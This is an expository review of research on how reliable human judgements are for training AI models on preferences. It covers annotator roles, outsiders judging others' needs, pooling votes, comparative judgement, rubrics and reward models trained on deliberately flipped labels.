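Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely say what role annotators' judgements are meant to play. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on such judgements.) Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide independent evidence about facts or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they may have authority, which means that developers should follow their decision because of who they are (for example, a representative sample of the public), not because they are likely to be right.

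Disagreement means something different in each case, and so does unreliability. The last column below draws out what Coyne's account implies:

| Role | What disagreement means | What would make the judgements unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Someone has misread what the designers want | They differ from what the designers would have chosen |
| Evidence about facts | Someone is wrong | They are a poor guide to the truth, even if annotators agree |
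| Evidence about preferences | People want different things, which is what the developer is trying to measure | The annotators are unrepresentative, or misjudge what others want |
| Authority | People want different things, and a fair procedure has to settle it | The group is unrepresentative, or people misunderstood what they were deciding |

Agreement scores therefore suit only the first two rows. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers said they were training a model on their own preferences, and they preferred annotators who agreed with them at least 75 percent of the time. Anthropic's researchers, in the study that found about 63 percent agreement between themselves and crowd workers, mostly let the workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. That score would be poor if the workers were supposed to copy the researchers, but it might accurately reflect differences of opinion if they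 were supposed to show how people's views vary.

Wavering is a problem in every row, though. A group's vote is hard to treat as a decision if it reverses when the two texts swap sides on the screen, however representative the group is.

Coyne suspects that vague instructions produce what he calls fragmentation, in which some annotators follow the company's wishes, others an outside standard and others their own views. In its instructions, OpenAI asked for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. Coyne suggests that fragmentation may partly explain low agreement between annotators, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from agreement scores alone. A researcher could test it by asking three separate groups about the same pairs, giving each group one of the three questions above. If agreement within each group were much higher than under the vague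 instruction, fragmentation would be a good explanation.

Ordinary annotators rarely have authority in Coyne's sense, which requires a random or representative group and a developer who has agreed to be bound by its judgements. It is unclear why even a representative group should decide how one tenant likes their advice written. The tenant's wishes fit best under evidence about preferences, but the preferences are one person's rather than a community's, so even a perfectly representative sample of the public could be wrong about them.

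### Reading a stranger's feelings

To guess what the tenant would prefer, an annotator has to infer from a few lines how worried or angry the tenant is. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar skill using 729 social media posts from 123 Americans, who labelled their own posts with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the writer on at least two of these.

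The outsiders often missed the emotions the authors reported. For each emotion, the researchers compared the outsiders' majority vote with the author's label, and agreement (kappa) ranged from about 0 to 0.45. F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when outsiders miss an emotion or name one the author didn't, averaged 0.32 across emotions for people who resembled the author and 0.28 for people who didn't.

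Sharing an author's age group, gender and race seems to help annotators identify the author's emotions, but only slightly. When Li and colleagues scored annotators individually, similar annotators had an average F1 of 0.30 and dissimilar annotators 0.28. The gap was much larger when they scored each group's majority vote. On the median post, the vote of similar annotators had an F1 of 0.29, while that of dissimilar annotators scored zero, meaning that it included none of the author's emotions. But an emotion counted only if most of a group of three chose it, and people choosing from such a long list will often pick different words for much the same feeling.

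Some posts contained very few clues to how the author felt. One author wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove" and labelled it with love, excitement and optimism. Other posts were replies in Reddit discussions, and outsiders couldn't see the rest of the discussion. Outsiders did best when the author named the feeling, for example by writing "happy" or "thank you".

The authors' labels may also be wrong. Many authors chose "neutral" for posts that contained emotional language, and some labels looked careless. Li and colleagues kept these labels because nobody else can check what an author felt. An outsider who read such a post correctly would therefore be marked wrong. The tenant's request is also easier to interpret than a post about a dove, since the tenant wrote it to get a particular kind of help.

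### Rating someone else's conversation

*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the annotator's task. In the study, 39 crowd workers held 314 conversations of about 20 messages each with AI models. The workers described an emotional experience of their own in half of the conversations and asked about an assigned topic, such as the piano, in the rest. Afterwards, the workers rated how much they liked the conversation, and several other qualities, from 1 to 5.

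For 96 of these conversations, three outsiders read the transcript and answered the same questions as if they were the user. The table shows how closely their average ratings followed the user's, where 1 would mean that both put the conversations in the same order and 0 that their orders were unrelated:

| Quality | Personal experience | Assigned topic |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 0.14 | 0.35 |
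| Consistency of the AI's replies | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Similarity between the AI's style and the user's | -0.28 | 0.01 |
| Empathy (personal) or engagingness (topic) | 0.27 | 0.14 |

Only the 0.35, for overall preference on assigned topics, is statistically distinguishable from zero. The samples are too small to show whether outsiders find it easier to stand in for someone asking about pianos than for someone describing their own life, though that would be plausible. The 95 percent intervals for overall preference run from roughly -0.14 to 0.40 for personal conversations and from 0.07 to 0.58 for assigned topics.

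One user told the AI about moving out west in two weeks, and it replied, "That's exciting! How are you feeling about it?" The user and the outsiders both gave the conversation 4 for empathy, but the user gave it 1 for overall preference, while the outsiders' average was 3.67. The outsiders missed whatever spoiled the conversation for the user. The user also gave the AI's style the lowest possible score for similarity to their own, which may help explain the low preference score.

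In another conversation, about taxes, the user rated the AI's style as unlike their own, but the outsiders rated it as similar. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user started out fairly formal and felt pushed to match the AI's casual "Ah" and "huh". The outsiders may have noticed only that the two ended up sounding alike.

These correlations probably understate how well outsiders can judge. The outsiders didn't agree much with each other (alpha was below 0.25 on every question). With an alpha of 0.25, the average of three of their ratings would be expected to correlate at no more than about 0.7 with even a perfectly consistent user's ratings. With an alpha of 0.05, the limit would be about 0.37. Different users also rated different conversations, and some people are stricter than others. An outsider could correctly see that a user preferred one conversation to another and still get a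 low score, because the outsider didn't know how generous that user's ratings generally were. Asking the user and the outsider to choose between two replies to the same message would avoid this problem.

### Judging someone else's search

Chouldechova and Mease (2013) ran that kind of comparison on a much larger scale, using search results, in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*. They asked paid assessors to submit queries from their own Google history, and collected 23,530. Each query went to its owner and five other assessors. All six saw two lists of ten results side by side and were asked which list they would want if they had typed the query themselves. Assessors were not told which queries were their own, although they might have remembered.

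In five experiments, the researchers made one list worse, assuming that Google's own order was better on average. Choosing the better list scored +1, having no preference scored 0, and choosing the worse list scored -1. Owners scored higher in all five, but by only 0.003 to 0.049 points on average, and the difference was not statistically significant in the third and fourth.

Small differences can still save a lot of work. The number of judgements needed to show that one list is better falls with the square of the average score, so raising the average from 0.10 to 0.13 cuts the number by about 41 percent. Chouldechova and Mease calculated how many judgements each experiment would have needed:

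| How the worse list was made | Owners | Non-owners |
|---|---|---|
| Results 42 to 50 in place of results 12 to 20 | 19 | 24 |
| Two high results swapped with two lower ones | 191 | 322 |
| Results 11 and 12 moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 |
| Result 21 inserted into a list of results 12 to 20 | 1,381 | 1,545 |
| Results for the query without its third word | 24 | 43 |

Owning the query helped most in the last experiment, where the researchers might drop a word whose purpose the owner knew, such as "Mastercard" in a query about a credit card's warranty. Owners may also have recognised Google's original results, which formed the better list in the second, third and fifth experiments. But owners still did better in the first experiment, which largely avoided this problem by using lower-ranked results, and familiarity didn't help them in the third.

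"Better" here meant higher in Google's ranking, not more useful to the owner. An owner who sensibly preferred the other list for an unusual purpose would count as wrong, so the experiments may understate how much owners know about their own needs. A sixth experiment tested a real change that Google was considering. Non-owners disliked it, while owners were roughly neutral, closer to how ordinary users had behaved. Google kept the details secret, so the difference is hard to explain.

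A text's intended reader may judge it better than an outsider because they know what they wanted or because they know more about the subject. In *Relevance assessment*, Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) separated these explanations by comparing experts who had written the search topics, experts who hadn't, and non-experts who hadn't. The three groups agreed poorly about which documents were relevant. According to Chouldechova and Mease, however, the topic writers agreed more with the other experts than with the non-experts, so subject knowledge probably explains part of the intended reader's advantage. Changing the judges also produced small but consistent changes in how search systems ranked. Bailey and colleagues concluded that people with neither advantage may not be adequate substitutes.

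Later work suggests that short queries make the problem worse. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, had eight search researchers rejudge passages for a widely used set of queries that came with no description of what the searcher wanted. The overlap between judges was 0.15, compared with 0.30 to 0.49 in three older studies that provided descriptions. The newer study also used shorter passages and a finer scale, so missing descriptions may not fully explain the lower overlap. The original and new judgements put about 95 percent of pairs of search systems in the same order, although a few systems fell sharply in the ranking. This supports using such judgements to compare systems over many queries, but it doesn't show that they reflect what a particular searcher wanted.

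### What could a fuller briefing supply?

The annotator in the tenancy example doesn't know whether the tenant wants the money quickly or wants to prove a point. They also don't know where the flat is, what the contract says or whether the tenant needs the landlord's reference for the next flat. They don't have to live on what is left of the deposit, and they will never find out what happened. A briefing could give the tenant's purpose and the background facts in a few lines. It could also describe the stakes, though reading about being short of money is different from experiencing it. It couldn't include the result, because nobody knows it yet.

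Knowing a text's purpose can, in principle, make a large difference to how someone judges it. In Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues' *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), an AI judge compared two models' answers to standard coding questions from the viewpoints of different users. One model won 3 percent of comparisons when the judge took a beginner's viewpoint and 91 percent when it took an advanced user's. These viewpoints were an AI's ideas of what such users want, and real beginners may be less predictable.

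In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested how giving people context about a question affects their judgements of the responses. They took questions such as "Is coffee good for you?" and had AI models invent follow-up questions and answers, for example that the person asking has high blood pressure. Three people judged each pair of responses, either with or without this context. Without it, 66 to 71 percent of judgements matched the majority. The share was about 3 to 5 points higher when judges saw the context, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Judges who saw the context also gave fewer reasons based on style, tone or length.

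The paper reports that context can change which model wins, but among human judges this happened only when the models had also seen the context and could tailor their answers to it. When only the judges received the context, the winner stayed the same in all three match-ups, though sometimes by a smaller margin. Judges with context also had to check each answer against every item in it before choosing, so some of the extra agreement may have come from the checklist. Because the people in the briefings were invented, the study measures whether outsiders agreed with each other, not whether they chose what a real person would have wanted.

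Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, checked outsiders' guesses against people's real answers. They gave crowd workers profiles of people who had taken an opinion survey and asked them to guess which of two answers each person had chosen. The majority of three workers was right in 190 of 300 cases, or 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Dong and colleagues point out that even accurate profile information can be irrelevant, since knowing that someone is a doctor is little help in predicting what they like to drink. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three annotators considered only about a fifth of the facts in users' profiles relevant to a given request.

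The tenant's age and job would therefore probably help a judge less than one sentence saying "I need this money by Friday". Evidence from search supports this kind of briefing. *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (Sakai, Tao and colleagues) describes a 2008 study in which non-experts judged search results better after reading an expert's statement of what the searcher intended. But the expert can also misjudge what the searcher wants, and asking people what they want when they type the question is usually easier.

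### When the outsider is the better judge

People are not always good judges of answers written for them. The tenant may like B because it takes their side. Unless they know some law, they are no better able than the annotator to see that the deadline may be wrong, and they may be less able because they want it to be right. Their preference may also be unsteady, since the people who compared answers to their own old questions failed to repeat almost a third of their choices.

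Sakai and colleagues found that insiders also miss things. They wrote search topics and judged which web pages were relevant, while two outsiders judged the same pages. When the researchers rechecked pages that they had rejected and outsiders had accepted, they decided they had been wrong about almost half. They may have been swayed by knowing that someone else had accepted these pages, and they didn't recheck the pages they had originally accepted. The researchers also concluded that a judge's motivation and training may matter more than whether they wrote the topic.

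An outsider can also consider people other than the one asking. A tenant might be delighted with an answer that suggested hiding a burn on the carpet, but the landlord could fairly complain. The user's satisfaction doesn't settle every question. Coyne would leave factual questions, such as medication doses, to people who know the facts, and the question of whether a chatbot should take sides in political disputes to a representative group.

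Insiders are also hard to recruit. Chouldechova and Mease couldn't trace the people behind ordinary Google searches, so they asked assessors for their own queries. These had about half as many spelling errors as typical queries, so even this large sample of insiders was unusual. The researchers also expected people to drop out of any long study, leaving queries without owners.

Unlike an annotator, the tenant will eventually learn whether the advice worked, so a developer could ask them again two months later. But one outcome is weak evidence of an answer's quality, because a landlord who doesn't know the law may pay after receiving a confident but mistaken letter.

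## What can pooling judgements or changing the question repair?

A developer who can't reach the tenant or afford a housing lawyer can show the two answers to more people and take a majority vote. Voting removes errors that differ from person to person, but it keeps an error that most voters make and can make that error look like a firm result.

Suppose A is the better answer and each annotator has a two in three chance of choosing it. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of three picks A with probability (2/3)³ + 3 × (2/3)² × (1/3), or 74 percent, and a majority vote of nine does so 86 percent of the time. But suppose B's confident deadline misleads people, so that each annotator has only a 40 percent chance of choosing A. A majority vote of nine then picks A 27 percent of the time, and each extra pair of votes lowers that chance further.

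A real dataset probably contains both kinds of pair. In the last column below, each annotator is right 75 percent of the time on four-fifths of the pairs, but only a third of the time on the rest, which contain something misleading.

| Annotators voting | Each right 2/3 of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Mixture of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 40% | 67% |
| 3 | 74% | 35% | 73% |
| 9 | 86% | 27% | 79% |
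| Very many | 100% | 0% | 80% |

A single annotator is equally accurate in the first and last columns, so individual accuracy can't be used to tell which column describes a project. With enough votes, two separate panels would agree on every pair in the last column but would both be wrong about the same fifth of them.

These calculations also assume that there is one right answer. If 60 percent of tenants want short advice and 40 percent want long advice, a large panel will reliably report the majority's preference, which doesn't help the other 40 percent.

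### How many judgements make a reliable score?

Education researchers have the most experience of pooling comparisons, through a method called comparative judgement. Teachers or other assessors see two pieces of work at a time and choose the better one. Each piece is compared with several others, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the choices into scores. Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, studied 49 such assessments and found that the number of comparisons affected reliability. They suggested 10 to 14 comparisons per piece for a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90, according to Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*. Kinnear and colleagues also analysed 101 datasets and concluded that ten comparisons per piece are generally enough.

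The usual measure of reliability in this work is:

reliability = (variance of the scores - average squared standard error)/variance of the scores

With a standard error of 0.8, reliability is 0.93 if the scores have a standard deviation of 3, but only 0.72 if the standard deviation is 1.5. Essays that range from terrible to excellent are therefore easier to score reliably than two competent chatbot answers. Using earlier results to pick each new pair, as some software does, inflates the measure. Among sessions with fewer than 52 comparisons per item, Kinnear and colleagues found an average reliability of 0.92 with such software and 0.85 without it.

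In three of their datasets, members of the public compared cold-brew coffees, ice creams or pizzas, and reliability stayed below 0.8 despite more than 100 comparisons per product. The original researchers pointed out that people often like different foods, and more comparisons may not resolve such differences. Teachers marking essays have more of a shared standard, but a tenant's preference for sympathy or brevity may be more a matter of personal taste.

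AI preference data also differ from essay marking in which texts people can compare. A marker can compare any two of thirty essays on the same question, but nobody can sensibly compare an answer about deposits with one about antibiotics. Many answers appear in only one pair, so the simplest way to collect more judgements is to ask more people about that pair.

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, measured how much this helps. They took 100 exchanges from PRISM, each with two replies, and recruited Americans online to rate the replies on a slider. Some people read the replies and others heard a synthetic voice. For text, the reliability of one person's rating was 0.24, while the average of about nine people's ratings reached 0.74. For audio, the figures were 0.31 and 0.81. These results follow a standard formula, in which r is the reliability of one rating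 and n is the number of people:

pooled reliability = n × r/(1 + (n - 1) × r)

For text, pooling three people's judgements would give a reliability of about 0.49, and reaching 0.80 would take 13 people. Participants earned $12 an hour and spent an average of 79 seconds on each pair of texts, so nine people cost about $2.40 per pair, compared with 26 cents for one.

The figures describe ratings, not choices between A and B, and they include differences between replies to different prompts, which may be easy to see. A reliability of 0.74 therefore doesn't mean that nine people can usually identify the better of two replies. People who read the replies and people who heard them gave the higher average rating to the same reply on only 53 of the 100 prompts. Near-ties must account for some of this disagreement, but hearing the replies also seems to have changed some judgements, because the two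 groups favoured different replies on 68 percent of prompts that made sense only with the previous message and on 35 percent of the others. If the way researchers present a text sways a whole panel, adding more people won't correct the effect.

Pooling also makes professional judgements more reliable. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and AI systems grade legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. One professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, and the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96, as the formula predicts. But law graders tend to give higher marks for length, legible handwriting and legal jargon. If all 17 professors had those habits, averaging their marks would not remove the resulting bias.

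### How pooling magnifies a small advantage

Yang and colleagues compared two ways of asking lawyers for a judgement in their legal study, which also tested the effect of length. The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience and worked on 30 tasks, such as answering the arguments in an opponent's brief. The researchers produced documents of three standards by telling Claude Opus 4.6 to do excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including depth of analysis, precision and completeness.

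On each task, a lawyer took one document at each level and either compared them in pairs or scored each one against a rubric, a list of specific features that earn or lose points. Legal experts had written a separate rubric for each task. The study produced 1,530 comparisons and 1,539 rubric scores:

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
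| Single judgements that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks with excellent above good, after pooling | 25 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Tasks with good above intermediate, after pooling | 28 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Tasks with excellent above intermediate, after pooling | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the pooled judgements put the three levels in the intended order, and -1 means they reversed it. Pooled comparisons came close to the intended order, while pooled rubric scores did little better than chance.

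The gap between single judgements is much smaller. Each pair of levels in each task received about 17 comparisons. If every lawyer independently had a 66.9 percent chance of choosing the higher level, a majority of 17 would be right about 93 percent of the time. The pooled comparisons were right in 82 of 90 cases, or 91 percent. If the chance were 54.2 percent, a majority of 17 would be right only 64 percent of the time, and the pooled rubric scores were right 57 percent of the time. The gap between 0.908 and 0.150 is therefore largely due to pooling, which widens a difference of about 13 points between single judgements. A developer who buys one comparison per pair can expect it to be right 66.9 percent of the time.

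By the same arithmetic, pooling votes would magnify a shared error. When the researchers made the weaker document the longer one, lawyers chose the excellent document only 43.7 percent of the time. If 17 lawyers each had that chance of choosing it, their majority would do so only about 30 percent of the time.

### What the constructed levels leave untested

Yang and colleagues had to define quality independently of both methods, because using one to define it would have given that method an advantage. Varying the instructions solves this problem, but a document then counts as excellent because the model was told to make it excellent. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience thought the differences were realistic, but another AI model chose the excellent document over the good one only 69 times out of 100. Nobody tested which document would have served a client best.

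All six qualities also rose and fell together, whereas a real memo can be deep but imprecise, or thorough but unclear. The researchers had an AI judge assess documents that were strong in some qualities and weak in others, and again found an advantage for comparisons, but no lawyers judged these documents. The instructions may have left stylistic traces that lawyers could recognise without following the legal argument.

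The most senior lawyers agreed with the intended order least often. Those with at least 20 years' experience chose the higher level 56 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference could be chance. They may also have rushed, or valued something that the instructions didn't vary, such as getting to the point.

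The poor result for rubrics is also hard to interpret. On about three quarters of the criteria that could earn points, documents from different levels received the same score. The rubrics may have missed what made one document better, or the documents may have differed little in what the rubric writers thought a client needed. Nagl objects that real answers differ in which legal issues they cover, and rubrics are good at recording that. A comparison also can't show that both documents are bad, or show their author what went wrong.

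### Are comparisons better than ratings?

The lawyers' comparison task involved two documents and an overall judgement, while their rubric task involved one document and a list of criteria. A third group giving each document an overall mark out of ten would have helped to separate the effects of these two differences.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, ran something close to that missing test on ordinary chatbot answers. They had 33 computer science students rate individual answers from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compare the same answers in pairs, with the option of having no preference. Two students judged each of 720 pairs. They agreed on which answer was better, or that neither was, for 54 percent of pairs when preferences were inferred from their ratings and 59 percent when they compared the answers directly, with similar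 kappa (0.38 and 0.40). Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons produce better data.

This result is consistent with the legal study. The students' answers had no intended order, so the researchers could measure only agreement, and two methods can produce equal agreement without being equally accurate. But the result suggests that the lawyers' rubrics may have done badly for reasons other than the lack of a second document.

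Individual students often gave different verdicts under the two methods. Their ratings and comparisons matched on 60 percent of pairs and favoured opposite answers on about 12 percent. The rest were ties under one method but not the other. As with the gamblers who chose one bet and priced the other higher, the form of the question may have changed the preference. But the students didn't repeat either task, so some may simply have changed their minds.

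The two formats also produced serious disagreement on largely different pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few pairs are ambiguous in every format. But only two students judged each pair, so serious disagreement can easily arise by chance, and the overlap would be low even if some pairs were always difficult.

### Ranking systems and judging single answers

Comparisons may be more useful for ranking whole AI systems than for judging particular answers. If one system wins 55 percent of 1,000 independent votes, the margin of error is about three points, so that system is very probably more popular. But knowing which system wrote an answer would be a poor way to predict whether it won a particular vote.

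Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. Five experts ranked research reports by six AI systems, three reports at a time, and the researchers checked how well an automated scoring method matched their preferences. Agreement was 0.40 for the ordering of systems and 0.25 for preferences between individual reports, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The system-level figure is only moderate, but it rises to 0.70 when one system, Elicit, is excluded. The researchers had reformatted Elicit's reports in a way that may have put the experts off. The distinction between systems and single reports is sensible, but a ranking of six systems is weak evidence for it.

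The experts agreed with each other on 55.0 percent of pairs when a tie against a win counted as a disagreement. Hwang and colleagues say that half credit for such cases raises agreement to 82.9 percent. But half credit could raise it to at most 77.5 percent, so they probably gave full credit. If so, the experts picked opposite winners in about 17 percent of pairs, and most of their disagreements were about whether to call a tie.

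An overall preference also revealed little about specific qualities. When experts chose questions close to their own field, the automated score for how fully a report covered the question matched their overall preference on only 25 percent of pairs, but matched their ratings of coverage on 58 percent. Some experts cared most about relevance and others about whether the citations supported the claims, so a preference for one report could reflect either priority.

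### What happens to a reward model when labels flip?

A reward model also pools judgements by fitting patterns across thousands of pairs, so it can learn from data in which individual labels are often wrong. To test how many labels can be wrong, Wu deliberately reversed some of the labels in about 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset and trained two small models on them.

The experiment measured accuracy, which is how often a model gave the higher score to the answer people had chosen, and the reward margin, which is the average amount by which that answer's score exceeded the other's. Flipping about 16 percent of the labels halved the smaller model's margin, and flipping about 33 percent halved the larger model's. Accuracy fell much less, by 0.9 points with 10 percent of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20 percent and 4.5 points with 30 percent. It fell to chance only at 50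 percent, where the labels carry no information.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains much of this. If 80 percent of annotators would choose A over B, the formula puts A's score 1.39 above B's. If a random 30 percent of labels flip, A's share falls to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62 percent. The gap shrinks by almost two thirds, to 0.49, but A still has the higher score. With enough data, random flips lower a model's confidence in the order without changing the order itself.

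Wu is more worried, with some reason, because a developer who checks only accuracy would barely notice the damage. With 30 percent of labels flipped, the models disagreed with the undamaged version on about 20 percent of test pairs. Many of those changes cancelled out in the accuracy score because some moved towards the human label and others away from it. When Wu had the models pick the best of up to 64 answers, their advantage over picking at random also shrank as more labels were flipped, reaching zero at 50 percent.

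Wu flipped labels deliberately, so the flips don't show how often annotators make errors, and neither do the missed swaps in the choice blindness experiment. Random clicking also does less harm than it may seem to, since it gives the opposite label only half the time. About a third of labels would have to be random to flip 16 percent of them, and about two thirds to flip 33 percent. These random labels would be in addition to any errors already in the original dataset.

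Pooling handles random flips best. Wu also tested a more systematic error by reversing the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest margins. This nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30 percent with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Wu argues that annotators are most likely to be inconsistent on the small-margin pairs, so their errors could do more damage than random ones.

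However, the experiment used a model's margin to select those "hard" pairs, and people may find different pairs hard. A model without knowledge of tenancy law might give the two deposit answers almost equal scores, although a housing lawyer would find the choice easy. The experiment also reversed every label in the group, whereas undecided people would mislabel about half. It shows that concentrated errors can be very harmful, but not that annotators' errors are concentrated in that way.

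### Which remedy suits which error?

Wu suggests replacing single labels with confidence ratings, tournaments that check for consistency, or procedures in which annotators state their criteria before choosing, but tested none of them. Each addresses a different problem, and other researchers have evidence on some of them.

A tie option helps when annotators have no preference and would otherwise guess. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, readers seem to have called ties when they had little or no preference. Their slider ratings of the two replies differed by an average of 3.3 points out of 100 when they called a tie, compared with 41.7 when they picked a winner. But a tie can hide a weak preference. If 60 percent of people lean towards A and all must choose, a panel of 100 will have a majority for A about 97 percent of the time. If everyone with a weak leaning calls a tie, the votes no longer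 show that leaning. A tie option is therefore most useful when a project collects only a few votes per pair.

Confidence ratings keep weak preferences in the data and mark them as weak. In the three-day retest, people repeated strong preferences somewhat more often than slight ones, although the sample was small. A developer could give uncertain labels less weight or send those pairs to more people. An AI system's ratings might help find such pairs. Broukhim and colleagues found that one person's ratings picked the same winner as the full panel on 76 to 78 percent of the prompts where the AI's ratings of the answers differed most, but on only about half of those where they differed least. They suggest using two raters for the first group and three for the rest. However, people and the AI system may both overrate the same long answer, which would make the pair look easy. An annotator who believes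 the fourteen-day deadline will probably also report high confidence.

Showing an annotator the same pair more than once reveals how much they waver, but it is a poor way to improve a label. Asking one person nine times averages out their changes of mind but keeps their tastes and mistakes. Asking nine people once each provides more information about what people in general prefer. So a project might repeat a small share of pairs to measure wavering and spend the rest of its budget on new annotators. Repeats can also identify inconsistent annotators to exclude, though the evidence on such filtering suggests that it may remove a point of view along with the noise.

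Written criteria help when annotators interpret the question differently, as with Hwang and colleagues' coverage ratings. In a German mock exam that Nagl reviews, the spread between graders' marks on an 18-point scale was 5.25 points without a point scheme and 2.94 with one. But criteria take time to apply. Hwang and colleagues' experts needed 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports, and 90 when they also judged specific qualities.

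Criteria can also lead annotators to make the same error. Yang and colleagues point out that if a rubric rewards the wrong things, collecting more annotations won't correct the error. A rubric for the tenancy question might award a point for stating the landlord's deadline. Every annotator would then give B the point, so their agreement would be high.

Checking the deadline may be a better use of the money than collecting more votes. At the speed of Broukhim and colleagues' readers, eight extra votes take about ten and a half minutes of paid time. That might be enough for one person to look up the rules on deposits and notice that the tenant never named a country.
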